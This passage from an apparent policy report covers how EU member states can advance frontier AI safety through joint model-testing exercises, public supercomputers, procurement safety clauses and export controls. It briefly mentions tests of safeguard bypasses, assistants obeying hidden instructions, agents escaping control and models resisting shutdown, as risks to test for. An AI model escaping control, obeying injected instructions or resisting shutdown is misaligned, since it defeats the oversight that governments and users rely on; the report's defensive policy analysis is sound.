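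Because the AI Office regulates the companies whose models the other network members test, a British or Japanese tester might hesitate to mention a confidential finding in front of its officials, who could use it against the developer. That is a good reason for Germany to seek its own seat for an institute that has no regulatory tasks. Smaller countries could ask the AI Office to brief the AI Board, where every member state is represented, after each network meeting.

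### Testing the same model in several countries

The network's main practical work has been to run the same tests in several countries and compare the results. In the November 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it invented facts instead of relying on a text it had been given.

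The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the network's members documented their methods so they could discuss how differences between the methods affected the results. They tested a model on two platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from Britain, and debugged the code together. They found that seemingly small differences in method could noticeably change a model's score.

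Differences in how institutes run tests matter to a government that relies on foreign results. If a British institute finds that a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks and a French institute finds that it completes a third, both may be right, because one may have given the model more attempts or a larger token limit, or judged partly correct answers more generously. A minister who doesn't know this may conclude that one institute is wrong.

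The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The participants gave two openly available models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

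The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Both people and an AI model judged the answers, and they did not always agree. An institute that uses an AI judge to save money therefore needs people to check a sample in each language. The exercise left out most EU languages, so its findings may not hold for Polish or Greek.

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the same nine participants tested agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The participants tested both openly available and proprietary models on tasks from public collections. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes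 the aim as aligning the participants' approaches. Because agent testing was so new, the participants focused on problems of method rather than on the models' scores.

The United States, which helped lead the pilot, is not listed among the participants in the second or third exercise. That weakens the network because the most advanced developers are American.

The exercises have produced common guidance. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network completed its first document on best practice. The document is for evaluators outside the AI companies and explains how to choose tests that fit the question, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep useful logs. INESIA has also advised evaluators who are short of staff and computing capacity to ask first what decision a test will inform and which result would change that decision. It suggests they then start with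 light tests and run deeper ones only if those find something. A country with a team of ten could follow this advice without belonging to the network.

These exercises used openly available models and public tasks, which suited them because every participant could use both without a developer's permission. None of the exercises measured how dangerous an unreleased frontier model was. The network has yet to show that its members will share findings that a developer or a government wants to keep secret.

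### What partners hold back

An institute may withhold a finding because the developer made confidentiality a condition of access, because the institute's own government classified the result, or because the test itself is sensitive. In an article written for the network, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but accepts "selective disclosure", or withholding details such as biological or chemical test questions and successful ways around a model's safeguards. Another institute would often need those details to repeat the test.

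Suppose British testers find that an unreleased model can take control of a type of pump controller that German waterworks use. Britain's cybersecurity agency could warn its German counterpart, BSI, about the weakness in the controller without naming the model. The waterworks could then protect themselves. But DE-AISI could not check the finding or look for the same ability in similar models, and the German government would not know to raise the matter with the developer or the AI Office.

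The British testers, like developers, might hesitate to share confidential findings with DE-AISI because the findings could reach a regulator. Clear German rules on confidentiality would reassure both.

Pralle and colleagues warn that Germany will depend on foreign institutes until DE-AISI has built up its own capacity. Those institutes also depend on others. While the White House was keeping new models from the British institute, Britain had no early results on them to share. The US government may also object if the British institute shares findings about an American model with third countries, and the institute will probably be careful not to risk its own access.

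A government can improve its chances by preparing before there is anything to share:

- Its institute can ask developers to agree in advance that it may share results with named partner institutes.
- The partners can settle who may pass a finding on, and whether it may go to a regulator or the AI Office.
- They can agree to write a short unclassified warning alongside each classified report.
- Testers who may receive classified reports need security clearance that the partner country recognises.

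A government also needs something to offer in return. In April the British technology minister, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute after its tests of Mythos, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Britain cannot give all of them the same attention, and the Seoul statement bases cooperation on "reciprocity". A small country would have results that London lacks if it ran tests that nobody abroad will run, such as checks by a Finnish team of how well safeguards work in Finnish.

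Countries with no findings of their own to exchange benefit most when institutes publish their results. Every European agency could read the British results on Mythos, even if its government had no agreement with Britain. A member state that pays for tests should therefore publish what it safely can, even if its partners do not always do the same.

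## Paying for public compute and safety research

A government that wants its own test results has to pay for researchers and for computers to run the tests. Member states may fund research in parallel with the EU, so a grant to a university laboratory usually doesn't need EU approval.

National governments also control about nine of every ten euros of public research money in the EU. Together they budgeted €130.2 billion for research and development in 2025, or 0.69% of GDP, according to Eurostat figures that Portugal Global reprinted. Horizon Europe, the EU's own research programme, has about €93 billion for the seven years to 2027, or roughly €13 billion a year.

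Public research budgets vary widely between countries. Luxembourg budgeted €917 per inhabitant, Denmark €627 and Germany €554, while Eunews (2026) reports €57 for Hungary and €19 for Romania. Romania's total is about €360 million, less than the budget of one large German supercomputer. Even in rich countries, much of the money is hard to redirect, because over a third of the EU total goes to the general advancement of knowledge, mostly through universities, which decide for themselves what to study.

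### How EuroHPC shares the bill and the computing time

Public compute is computing capacity that a state owns or pays for and allocates to researchers, companies or agencies. Much of the EU's public compute comes through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body in which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. By September 2025 it had bought 11 machines, three of them among the ten fastest in the world (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

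A EuroHPC machine comes about in four steps:

1. A state, or a group of states, offers to host a machine and commits to part of the cost.
2. EuroHPC and the host sign a hosting agreement. The draft that EuroHPC JU (2022) published for mid-sized machines has clauses on confidentiality, conflicts of interest and personal data, among other things.
3. EuroHPC buys the machine and owns it, and the host's computing centre runs it.
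4. EuroHPC and the host divide the computing time according to what each has paid. EuroHPC opens its share to users across Europe, and the host state allocates the rest under its own rules.

The European Commission puts the budget for JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, at up to €500 million. The EU pays half, and the German federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. Buying, installing and maintaining the machine accounted for about €273 million, according to EuroHPC JU (2023), and much of the rest pays for running it. Computing time is divided in proportion to investment, according to insideHPC's *EuroHPC and Forschungszentrum Jülich in Hosting Agreement for Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2022), so German authorities control about half of it.

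JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and was the first machine in Europe able to perform 10^18 calculations per second, according to SpaceDaily. About €55 million more, from EuroHPC, the federal ministry and two German states, pays for an "AI factory" that helps companies and researchers use it (JARA's *Europe's AI Booster*). The project includes JARVIS, a planned module for running finished models rather than training new ones (heise online's *JUPITER*). JARVIS would suit a safety institute well, since most testing means running finished models.

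Small countries can buy a share of a supercomputer in another country. LUMI, in Finland, belongs to a consortium of about ten countries, including Denmark, Estonia and Belgium, which divide half of its computing time according to their contributions.

France built its main public AI machine, Jean Zay, without EuroHPC. The national research centre CNRS runs it near Paris. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, France's audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), reports that a recent extension costing about €45 million raised its computing power from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is 10^15 calculations per second). CNRS alone pays the electricity bill of roughly €3.4 million a year. Researchers who publish their work openly can mostly use the machine free of charge, and demand is more than five times its capacity. A much larger successor, Alice Recoque, which EuroHPC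 is co-financing, was due by the end of 2026.

The next step is the "AI gigafactory", a site with about 100,000 advanced chips that private investors would largely pay for. The EU has announced a €20 billion fund for these sites. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) gives as one reason for building them that the next frontier models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The proposed rules reproduced by EU Monitor require the company that represents each consortium to have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or companies established there. The rules contain much less about who may train which models on the site, so governments that contribute money should settle this before they sign.

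### What a public machine could train

At JUPITER's official speed, reaching the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, would take 10^25 ÷ 10^18 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. But the official speed refers to the very precise arithmetic that scientists use for simulations. AI training makes do with less precise numbers, on which each of these chips can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Training runs typically achieve perhaps a third of that, which gives:

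- 24,000 chips × 10^15 × 1/3 = 8 × 10^18 operations per second
- 10^25 ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

The same calculation gives very different results for the other machines. Jean Zay's row counts only its newest chips.

| Machine | Chips | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay | about 1,450 | about 8 months |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | about 2 weeks |
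| A gigafactory | about 100,000 | 3 to 4 days |

Germany could use its half of JUPITER to train a model above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month, if it shut out all other users. This would not match the leading developers, whose newest models probably took far more operations. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy all of JUPITER for about four years.

Testing needs far less compute. The British institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network used at most a billion tokens. A large open model such as Llama 3.1 405B performs a little under 10^12 operations per token, so the same test on that model would take about 10^21 operations, or one ten-thousandth of the threshold. JUPITER could run it in under a minute at full efficiency, and in little more than an hour at 1% efficiency.

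A national supercomputer can run open models with their safeguards removed, and it can host the simulated networks that testers let AI agents attack. It cannot run the most advanced proprietary models, because their developers do not share the weights.

### Writing safety into the allocation rules

The simplest measure is to reserve supercomputer time for safety testing. One percent of Germany's share of JUPITER is about a million chip-hours a year, enough to run 120 chips around the clock. If the machine runs for six years, that time costs roughly €400,000 a year. The German institute could then start testing an open model on the day it is released, instead of applying for time and waiting months for a decision.

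A government can also attach conditions to the computing time it gives away. For instance, it could require anyone who plans a training run above a certain size to inform the national safety institute first, protect the weights against theft, and let the institute test the model before publishing it. The last condition would give the institute access to models before release, which no member state can demand under the AI Act. The Act probably does not prohibit such conditions, because the state would be setting terms for the use of its own property, not for the sale of AI in the EU.

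No member state appears to do either of these things. The JUPITER AI Factory focuses on fields such as healthcare, energy, climate change and education. Britain comes closest, since its institute has priority access to the state's computers. The EuroHPC regulation lets the Commission obtain direct access for emergencies and for cases that the EU considers essential to its security. The Commission could probably use that clause to investigate a dangerous open model, but a national government could not invoke it alone.

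OpenAI and Anthropic do not need JUPITER, so conditions on public compute would mostly bind universities and small companies, whose models are usually less dangerous. If the paperwork took too long, those users would rent chips from a commercial provider instead. A size threshold would avoid most of these problems by applying the conditions only to the few projects that come near the AI Act's own limit.

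### Permits and power for data centres

Private developers that train models in Europe need land and a great deal of electricity, and both depend on national decisions. Local or regional authorities usually issue building permits, and national regulators and grid operators decide who gets a grid connection and when.

Governments have used these powers forcefully, but not because of AI risk. Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for several years because the network lacked capacity. The Dutch government halted permits for the largest data centres for nine months in 2022 and later confined such centres to two areas in the north. France has instead promoted data centres, and during its AI summit in February 2025 it announced €109 billion of private investment, mainly in them. According to the Cour des comptes, the state investment bank Bpifrance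 is in a joint venture with an Emirati fund and two AI companies for a 1.4-gigawatt campus.

Planning law is poorly suited to regulating what happens inside a data centre. A permit can limit noise, water use or waste heat, but a court would probably strike out a condition on which models the tenant may train, because that has little to do with land use. Such a condition would also raise the same doubts under the AI Act as a national training licence.

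Security conditions are more realistic. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, already covers data-centre providers. However, the country where a provider has its main EU establishment supervises it, so Irish authorities may supervise a data centre near Paris. A government has more influence where it invests. As a shareholder in the French campus, Bpifrance could press for protection against theft of model weights and for an agreed procedure to shut down an agent that has escaped its operator's control. A developer might also accept such terms in return for a fast grid connection.

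### What France paid for, and what it did not

The Cour des comptes examined how France had carried out its national AI strategy since 2018. Its report separates what the government announced from what it committed and paid out. In the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, the state committed just under €1.3 billion, a figure the auditors struggled to reconstruct. The government had planned €128 million for higher education outside doctoral programmes, and spent none of it.

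For the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, the government first announced €1.5 billion and then budgeted a third less.

| Second phase, € million | Budgeted | Committed by June 2025 | Paid by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 109 | 50 |
| Embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 |
| *of which evaluation and safety of models* | *36* | *0* | *0* |
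| Adoption by companies | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Total | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |

The budget set aside 3.4% for evaluation and safety, meant for INESIA, France's national evaluation institute. By mid-2025 the government had not committed any of this money or chosen a body to manage it. Most of the money in the row above went to other things, such as chips for cars and factories.

The auditors blame slow procedures more than a shortage of money. The prime minister must approve any investment above €15 million, a step that takes months. The government announced its flagship research clusters in late 2021 and committed the first money to them in late 2024. Jean Zay's extension was much quicker. The government announced it in June 2023, committed the money that December, and had paid nearly all of it by June 2025. The extension was a single purchase of chips, whereas a research programme needs juries,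 contracts and people.

The audit also shows that a carefully planned programme can miss the main development in its field. France began designing a €73 million AI research programme in late 2021 and consulted scientists widely, but the plan did not make generative AI a priority. The programme did include work on trustworthy AI, which the auditors link to the risk of AI running out of control. ChatGPT was more than a year old when the CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024) announced the programme's official launch. A government that funds safety research should therefore leave part of the money unassigned, so that researchers can turn to a danger nobody foresaw.

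In September 2026 Inria, one of INESIA's members, launched a €13.5 million programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems (LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026)). It is unclear whether the money is new or part of the €36 million. The budget is below the threshold for the prime minister's approval, which may have saved some time.

The evaluation programme's funding is still small. Three months earlier, the same investment plan, France 2030, had given €25 million to research on greener digital technology, according to the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement's *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026). France 2030 puts the plan's total AI spending at €3.3 billion, so the evaluation programme is about 0.4% of it.

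In June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised another €655 million for AI. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) lists infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industry as uses for the money, but not safety. The €655 million did not clearly appear in the draft 2027 budget that the government presented in October, as Boero (2026) pointed out in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*.

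### Programmes in other countries

Few other member states seem to have a programme like Inria's. Germany funds much relevant work through the regular budgets of its research centres, above all CISPA, a security research centre in Saarbrücken. The German government's cybersecurity innovation agency, the Cyberagentur, has also commissioned research on how to evaluate generative models for security purposes. The main Dutch programme, AiNed, has about €200 million but mostly helps companies and researchers apply AI. Neither country appears to have a sizeable grant programme devoted to the dangers of frontier models.

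Governments often count research on "trustworthy AI" as safety research, which inflates the totals. The French project CSIA, for example, develops methods for trust in generative AI through about ten industrial uses (SystemX, *Industrial and responsible AI*, 2026). These methods will help factories that want to rely on AI, but they will not show whether a model can help build a weapon or can resist being shut down.

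Inria's €13.5 million is still respectable compared with British and EU-level funding. Britain's institute opened an international fund for alignment research, on making AI systems do what people intend, with £15 million in 2025. The AI Office's 2025 tender for outside help with testing models was worth about €9 million for the whole EU. For the price of a few kilometres of motorway, a medium-sized member state could become one of Europe's largest public funders of frontier safety research.

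Funding alone will not produce safety researchers. The Cour des comptes found that France's research clusters mainly paid for temporary posts, while private companies offered salaries that universities could not match. The problem is worse in safety research, because the people who can do it are the ones AI developers most want to hire. Ten permanent posts would probably do more for a country than thirty two-year contracts.

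### Does public compute make the problem worse?

Some people who worry about frontier AI think governments should not subsidise computing capacity at all. Cheap compute lets more groups train powerful models, and public funders usually want them to publish the results. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. In 2022, for example, an international research project used Jean Zay to train Bloom, an openly available language model that the Cour des comptes rates as similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. Bloom was harmless, but a successor trained on a machine a hundred times larger might not be. Gigafactories also encourage a race, since their supporters present them as Europe's way to catch up with the United States and China.

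Supporters usually reply that independent scientists need compute to check companies' claims. Without it, only developers could study how large models behave, and governments would have to trust their findings. Researchers also need to train models themselves to learn, for instance, whether a safety method still works on larger models.

This reply is right, but it justifies much less capacity than governments are planning. Testing needs a tiny fraction of the compute that training needs, and evaluators' demand for one percent of a gigafactory's 100,000 chips does not justify building it. Independence is a better argument for gigafactories. In June 2026 European users lost access to Anthropic's best models because of an order from Washington, and a European model trained in Europe would not have disappeared that way. But the independence would be incomplete. EuroHPC had hoped to build JUPITER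 around European processors, but The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany's Exascale "Jupiter" Supercomputer* describes the result as essentially an Nvidia machine, and the United States can restrict exports of Nvidia's chips too.

The existing machines add little to the danger, because they are too small to train a model that rivals the leading ones and too many users share them. Gigafactories could change that, particularly if a single developer rented most of a site. A government asked to co-finance one could contribute on the condition that a share of the capacity is reserved for public testers and that models trained there are tested before release. It will have far less bargaining power once the investors have their money and the chips are running.

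## Setting safety conditions in public procurement

Before signing a contract with an AI company, a government can also bargain for test results, warnings and a right to end the contract. The AI Act gives it no power to demand most of these from a model developer. Public procurement, or what public bodies buy from companies, is worth around 15% of the EU's GDP, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules*.

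Purchasing conditions are legally safer than a national rule on AI, because a ministry can refuse an untested chatbot for its own staff without stopping the company from selling it to everyone else.

### What EU law asks of a buyer

Directive 2014/24/EU governs most large public purchases. For 2026 and 2027, the European Commission (2025) set the thresholds at €140,000 for goods and services bought by ministries and other central bodies, €216,000 for those bought by regional and local bodies, and €5,404,000 for building works. Below these thresholds, national rules apply, but a buyer still may not discriminate against foreign companies if the contract could interest them.

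For contracts above the EU value thresholds, the buyer must treat all bidders equally and publish its conditions in advance, so a ministry cannot add a safety test after it has seen the bids. Each condition must also be proportionate and linked to the subject of the contract. In *EVN* (2003), the Court of Justice rejected an Austrian electricity tender that awarded points for renewable power bidders could supply beyond what the buyer would use. The Court also held that a buyer may not award points for claims it cannot check.

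A ministry buying an AI assistant may ask how the developer tested the underlying model, but it cannot demand tests of models it will never use or a promise to stop training larger ones. It must also be able to verify the answers, so a ministry without its own testers needs help from a safety institute or an outside laboratory.

It is less clear whether a ministry buying a model to help draft letters may ask bidders if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A losing bidder could argue that the question has nothing to do with drafting letters. The ministry could reply that the directive allows conditions on how a supplier produces what it sells, and that testing is part of producing a model. No court appears to have ruled on this.

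A different directive, 2009/81/EC, applies when a state buys military equipment, or goods and services for security purposes that involve classified information. The European Commission (2025) set the directive's threshold for goods and services at €432,000 for 2026. A chatbot for a defence ministry's payroll office falls under the ordinary rules, while a tool for analysing classified reports falls under the defence rules. The defence rules let a buyer demand guarantees of secrecy and of supply in a crisis, and exclude a company on the basis of secret intelligence. Article 346 TFEU allows a state to set aside the EU's procurement rules altogether, but this rarely applies to commercial AI.

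### From specification to termination

A ministry should first ask suppliers what they can deliver. The directive allows such consultations if no company gains an unfair advantage from them. The ministry can then place safety conditions at five points:

1. Technical specifications describe what the product must do, for example that an assistant must not obey instructions hidden in a document it summarises. The ministry can require a test report as proof, but must accept equivalent evidence. A bid that fails a specification is out.
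2. Selection criteria concern the company, such as whether it has staff who can handle a security incident. The ministry may also exclude a company that performed badly on earlier public contracts or gave false information.
3. Award criteria give points for going further than the minimum. They suit things that only some bidders can offer, such as access to a new model before its release.
4. Performance clauses bind the winner for the life of the contract. Incident notices and audit rights belong here.
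5. Termination clauses list the grounds on which the ministry may leave. The directive guarantees this right only in a few cases, none of which concerns a dangerous model, so the ministry has to write its own.

Developers replace their models every few months, but a substantial change to a public contract requires a new tender unless the original contract clearly provided for it. An AI contract therefore needs a clause specifying when and how the supplier may replace the model.

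Many ministries will buy from an IT company that builds its product on another company's model. The IT company cannot promise test results that the model's developer refuses to share. The ministry should therefore ask bidders for a written commitment from the developer, and find out in the consultation whether developers will sign one. If the conditions are so demanding that nobody bids, the ministry may negotiate directly with a company, but it would have to start the procurement again to drop the conditions or change them substantially.

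Buyers can draw on the model contract clauses for AI that a group of public buyers, supported by the Commission, published in March 2025. The clauses follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so they are of limited use for addressing dangerous abilities in the underlying model.

### A contract for 10,000 officials

Suppose a ministry wants a writing and research assistant for 10,000 officials. At €20 a month each, four years would cost €9.6 million, far above the threshold. The contract could contain these terms:

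- Before the contract starts, the supplier hands over the results of safety tests on the exact model version the assistant will use, with the methods and the number of attempts. The tests cover data leaks, hidden instructions and help with cyberattacks.
- The supplier tells the ministry within 24 hours if it learns that the assistant has leaked data or exceeded its permissions, or that the same model has done so for another customer. A full report follows within a month.
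- The supplier gives 30 days' notice before it replaces the model or loosens its safeguards, and provides new test results. The ministry may keep the old version for another 90 days. Urgent security fixes need notice only afterwards.
- Twice a year, and after any serious incident, the ministry or a testing body of its choice may attack a separate copy of the assistant. The supplier may not block the testers' accounts.
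- If the ministry leaves, the supplier returns its conversations and settings in open formats, deletes its own copies and keeps the service running for up to six months at the same price.
- The ministry may leave without penalty if the supplier hides an incident, refuses an audit or fails to fix a serious fault within 15 working days.

The deadlines for incidents match those that NIS2 sets for operators, so a ministry that must itself report an attack gets the information in time. Developers will resist the second term most, because they will not want to discuss one customer's problems with another. But it is also the most valuable term, since a fault in a shared model will probably appear at another customer first. The supplier can leave out the other customer's name.

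The EU's Data Act gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers and, from January 2027, bans fees for switching. These rules do not help a ministry whose supplier cuts off a model overnight, as Anthropic had to do with its best models in June 2026. The supplier would probably argue that a government order released it from its obligations. The ministry should therefore require software that also works with a second model, and test it with that model every few months.

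### What France and Germany asked for

DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, arranged the largest public trial. Under DINUM's (2025) agreement, the state would test Mistral's proprietary models until June 2026 on dedicated infrastructure with France's cloud security label, SecNumCloud. It issued 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026.

DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), the state's evaluation of an AI assistant for civil servants, found that 65% of the testers surveyed would recommend it to a colleague. In an experiment with about 30 volunteers, officials took 28 minutes to summarise an article with the assistant and 33 without it, and their marks were slightly better with it. When asked about risks, 76% of the finance ministries' testers named errors and 60% named leaks of sensitive data. The evaluation measured use, satisfaction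 and time saved, but did not test whether an attacker could manipulate the assistant.

On 16 June the government opened the assistant to about a million state employees (Boursorama, *Fonction publique*, 2026). The evaluators were still surveying testers that month. The government also barred officials from using ChatGPT (Imperatrice, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, 2026). Its publicly known conditions concerned data protection and independence from foreign suppliers. There is no public sign that it required safety testing, although INESIA could have tested Mistral's models.

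Three French inspectorates recommended some of the terms a safety contract needs in *Le déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), a report dated April 2026. It calls for standard clauses that set out the supplier's responsibilities and let the buyer switch suppliers, and for contracts to cover documentation, audits and traceability. Its summary does not mention evaluation results or notice of incidents, which a buyer of frontier AI needs most.

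Military purchases follow a similar pattern. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, and stressed that the models would run on French-controlled infrastructure. In Germany, the armed forces' IT company, BWI, agreed in May 2025 to buy a Google cloud platform that works without any connection to Google or the internet. Isolation protects secrets, and it would also make it harder for an AI agent to escape. But neither buyer has published a requirement for safety tests of models. Such requirements matter more in military purchases than in civilian ones, because the AI Act does not cover systems for exclusively military use. The contract may be the only document that obliges the supplier to keep logs or report a malfunction.

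### SecNumCloud, a label with buying power

France's SecNumCloud label shows that a purchasing condition can change what very large companies offer. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, awards the label to cloud services that meet its security requirements and are protected from the laws of non-EU countries. Non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24% of a provider individually and 39% together, and providers must let customers recover all their data. Companies may sell cloud services in France without the label, but a law of May 2024 requires state bodies that hand particularly sensitive data to an outside provider to choose a service that meets the label's criteria, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*.

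Google and Microsoft could not meet the ownership rules themselves, so they licensed their technology to French-controlled companies, S3NS and Bleu, that could. The label has had less effect on spending than on suppliers. UGAP, the state's central purchasing body, bought €84 million of cloud services in 2025, up from €52 million. Labelled services accounted for €22 million, up from €20 million, so their share fell from 38% to 26%.

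The label covers the cloud but not the model running on it, so a chatbot that gives dangerous advice would give the same advice in a labelled data centre. A government could create a similar label for models, have its safety institute test them, and require the label for sensitive public uses. It would have to accept equivalent evidence from other countries, and should notify the Commission of the label, as Italy did with its guidelines for public offices. A model label would help more than a better contract at one ministry, because small towns could rely on it without testing models themselves.

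### The reforms of 2026

In June the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would create an EU framework with four assurance levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the framework as scaling up ideas such as SecNumCloud. According to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the lowest level would require providers to store and process data in the EU, and the highest would rule out interference from non-EU countries. Recital 10 of the proposal excludes the AI system and its model from the definition of a cloud service, so a ministry could buy at the highest level and still get an untested model.

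Article 32 of the proposal, in the text from the Council of the EU, would require buyers of innovative AI systems to award points for contributions to a European cloud and AI industry. It has no equivalent requirement for safety, but buyers could add their own safety criteria.

On 9 September the Commission also proposed to replace the three main procurement directives with one regulation. Under Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a law firm's summary, three changes would help a buyer that cares about safety:

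- Quality would normally count for at least 30% of the score, so the cheapest assistant would not win automatically.
- Buyers would have to consider cybersecurity and harmful dependencies throughout a purchase.
- They could exclude a supplier or end a contract on security grounds while the contract is running.

The regulation would also reduce governments' freedom to add national procurement rules. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and the rules would not apply until two years after they enter into force, so a ministry buying an assistant now cannot wait for them.

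### How much leverage a buyer has

Letier and colleagues put AI spending from 2023 to 2025 at €8.7 million for DINUM, €26.2 million for the ministries and €18.7 million for the national employment agency, a total of €53.6 million. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly €11.5 billion, and it has grown since. The last two rows of the table below assume a price of €20 per official per month.

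| Purchase | Value per year | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| French state bodies' AI spending, average 2023–2025 | €18 million | 0.2% |
| An assistant for 1 million French officials | €240 million | 2% |
| An assistant for 10 million officials across the EU | €2.4 billion | 21% |

France will spend more in future. But the €655 million that the prime minister promised for AI in June would be under 6% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, even if the state paid it all to the company in a single year.

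A member state cannot make a leading developer delay a model by threatening to buy elsewhere, but it can probably get things the developer can easily provide, such as existing test results, a place on the list for incident notices and a few weeks' warning of a new version.

France has much more influence over Mistral than over OpenAI, because Mistral's revenue is a small fraction of OpenAI's and the state is a prized customer. But Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, and by banning ChatGPT the government has given up what influence it had as a customer of OpenAI. Its influence over Mistral may shrink too, because a ministry that relies on one company for both its assistant and its defences will find it hard to leave. After hackers attacked the tax service in the summer, the state hired Mistral to strengthen the ministries' security (Bada, 2026, *Après le piratage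 des impôts, des ingénieurs de Mistral vont s'installer*).

Strict conditions can also lead officials to use unapproved tools. Of the officials in the French trial, 57% thought that other AI tools met their needs better. Letier and colleagues cite a survey suggesting that 40% of local government staff use AI tools without permission. An official who pastes a file into a private ChatGPT account bypasses every clause in the contract, so an approved assistant has to be good enough for people to use it.

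Governments could gain bargaining power by buying together. The current directive allows buyers from different member states to run a joint tender. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission could buy AI systems for national authorities once it had an agreement with at least two states. A joint tender would help small states most, because they could share lawyers and testers. But governments would have to agree on a product, and France's preference for French suppliers would not suit every government. The Commission would also become a large customer of companies whose models it supervises, which could make it reluctant to restrict a model that the authorities it buys for depend on.

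A quicker option is for several governments to buy separately but use identical safety clauses. A developer that has set up incident notices for one ministry can extend them to the others with almost no extra work, and it has less reason to expect the next buyer to accept weaker terms.

Ministries can also add safety conditions to contracts they already have. In September, France's budget minister told ministries to renegotiate IT contracts for lower prices because AI lets suppliers do the same work in less time (Loupia, 2026, *Avec l’IA, Bercy veut faire payer moins cher les prestations informatiques*). Ministries could use the same talks to require suppliers to disclose which AI agents they run on state systems and to report when one misbehaves. Such a small change would probably not need a new tender.

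## Controlling exports and foreign investment

Export licensing and foreign investment screening are compulsory, whereas purchasing conditions bind only companies that want a government contract. The Netherlands has used export licences to limit China's ability to make the chips that train AI models. Governments created licensing and screening to deal with hostile states, so neither is well suited to the danger of a model escaping control.

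### Who decides on an export

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the Dual-Use Regulation, exporters need a licence for everything on a common EU list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commission updates the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international export control groups. National authorities decide on the applications:

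1. The exporter applies in the state where it is established and names the buyer, the destination and the intended use.
2. The authority weighs its country's foreign and security policy, its international commitments and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on.
3. If another member state has refused an essentially identical export, the authority must consult that state, but may still grant the licence if it explains why.
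4. A licence normally lasts up to two years, and the authority can suspend or revoke it.

A member state that thinks an export could harm its essential security can ask another member state to refuse the licence, but the other state need not agree, and the Commission cannot veto the licence.

Governments can also control items that are not on the common list. Under Article 4, an authority can require a licence by telling an exporter that the item may be used in a chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. It is doubtful whether the military ground covers China. EU leaders declared an arms embargo on China in 1989, but the regulation refers to embargoes that the Council imposed by a decision or common position.

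Article 9 goes further by letting a state ban exports of any unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states, but doesn't need their approval. Under Article 10, the other states can then require a licence for a particular sale of the same item if they tell the exporter that the sale concerns them. In July 2026 the Commission published the national control lists of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Finland's list includes GPUs and TPUs, the processors that developers use to train most AI models.

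### The Dutch controls on ASML

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. It is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. China has never received one because the Dutch government, after American lobbying, let ASML's licence for a first sale lapse in 2019.

The Dutch measures since 2023 mainly concern the next best type, immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and a film of water under the lens. The 2024 order, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), defines them by two measurements. One is the smallest feature a machine can print, which the control lists calculate as:

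smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

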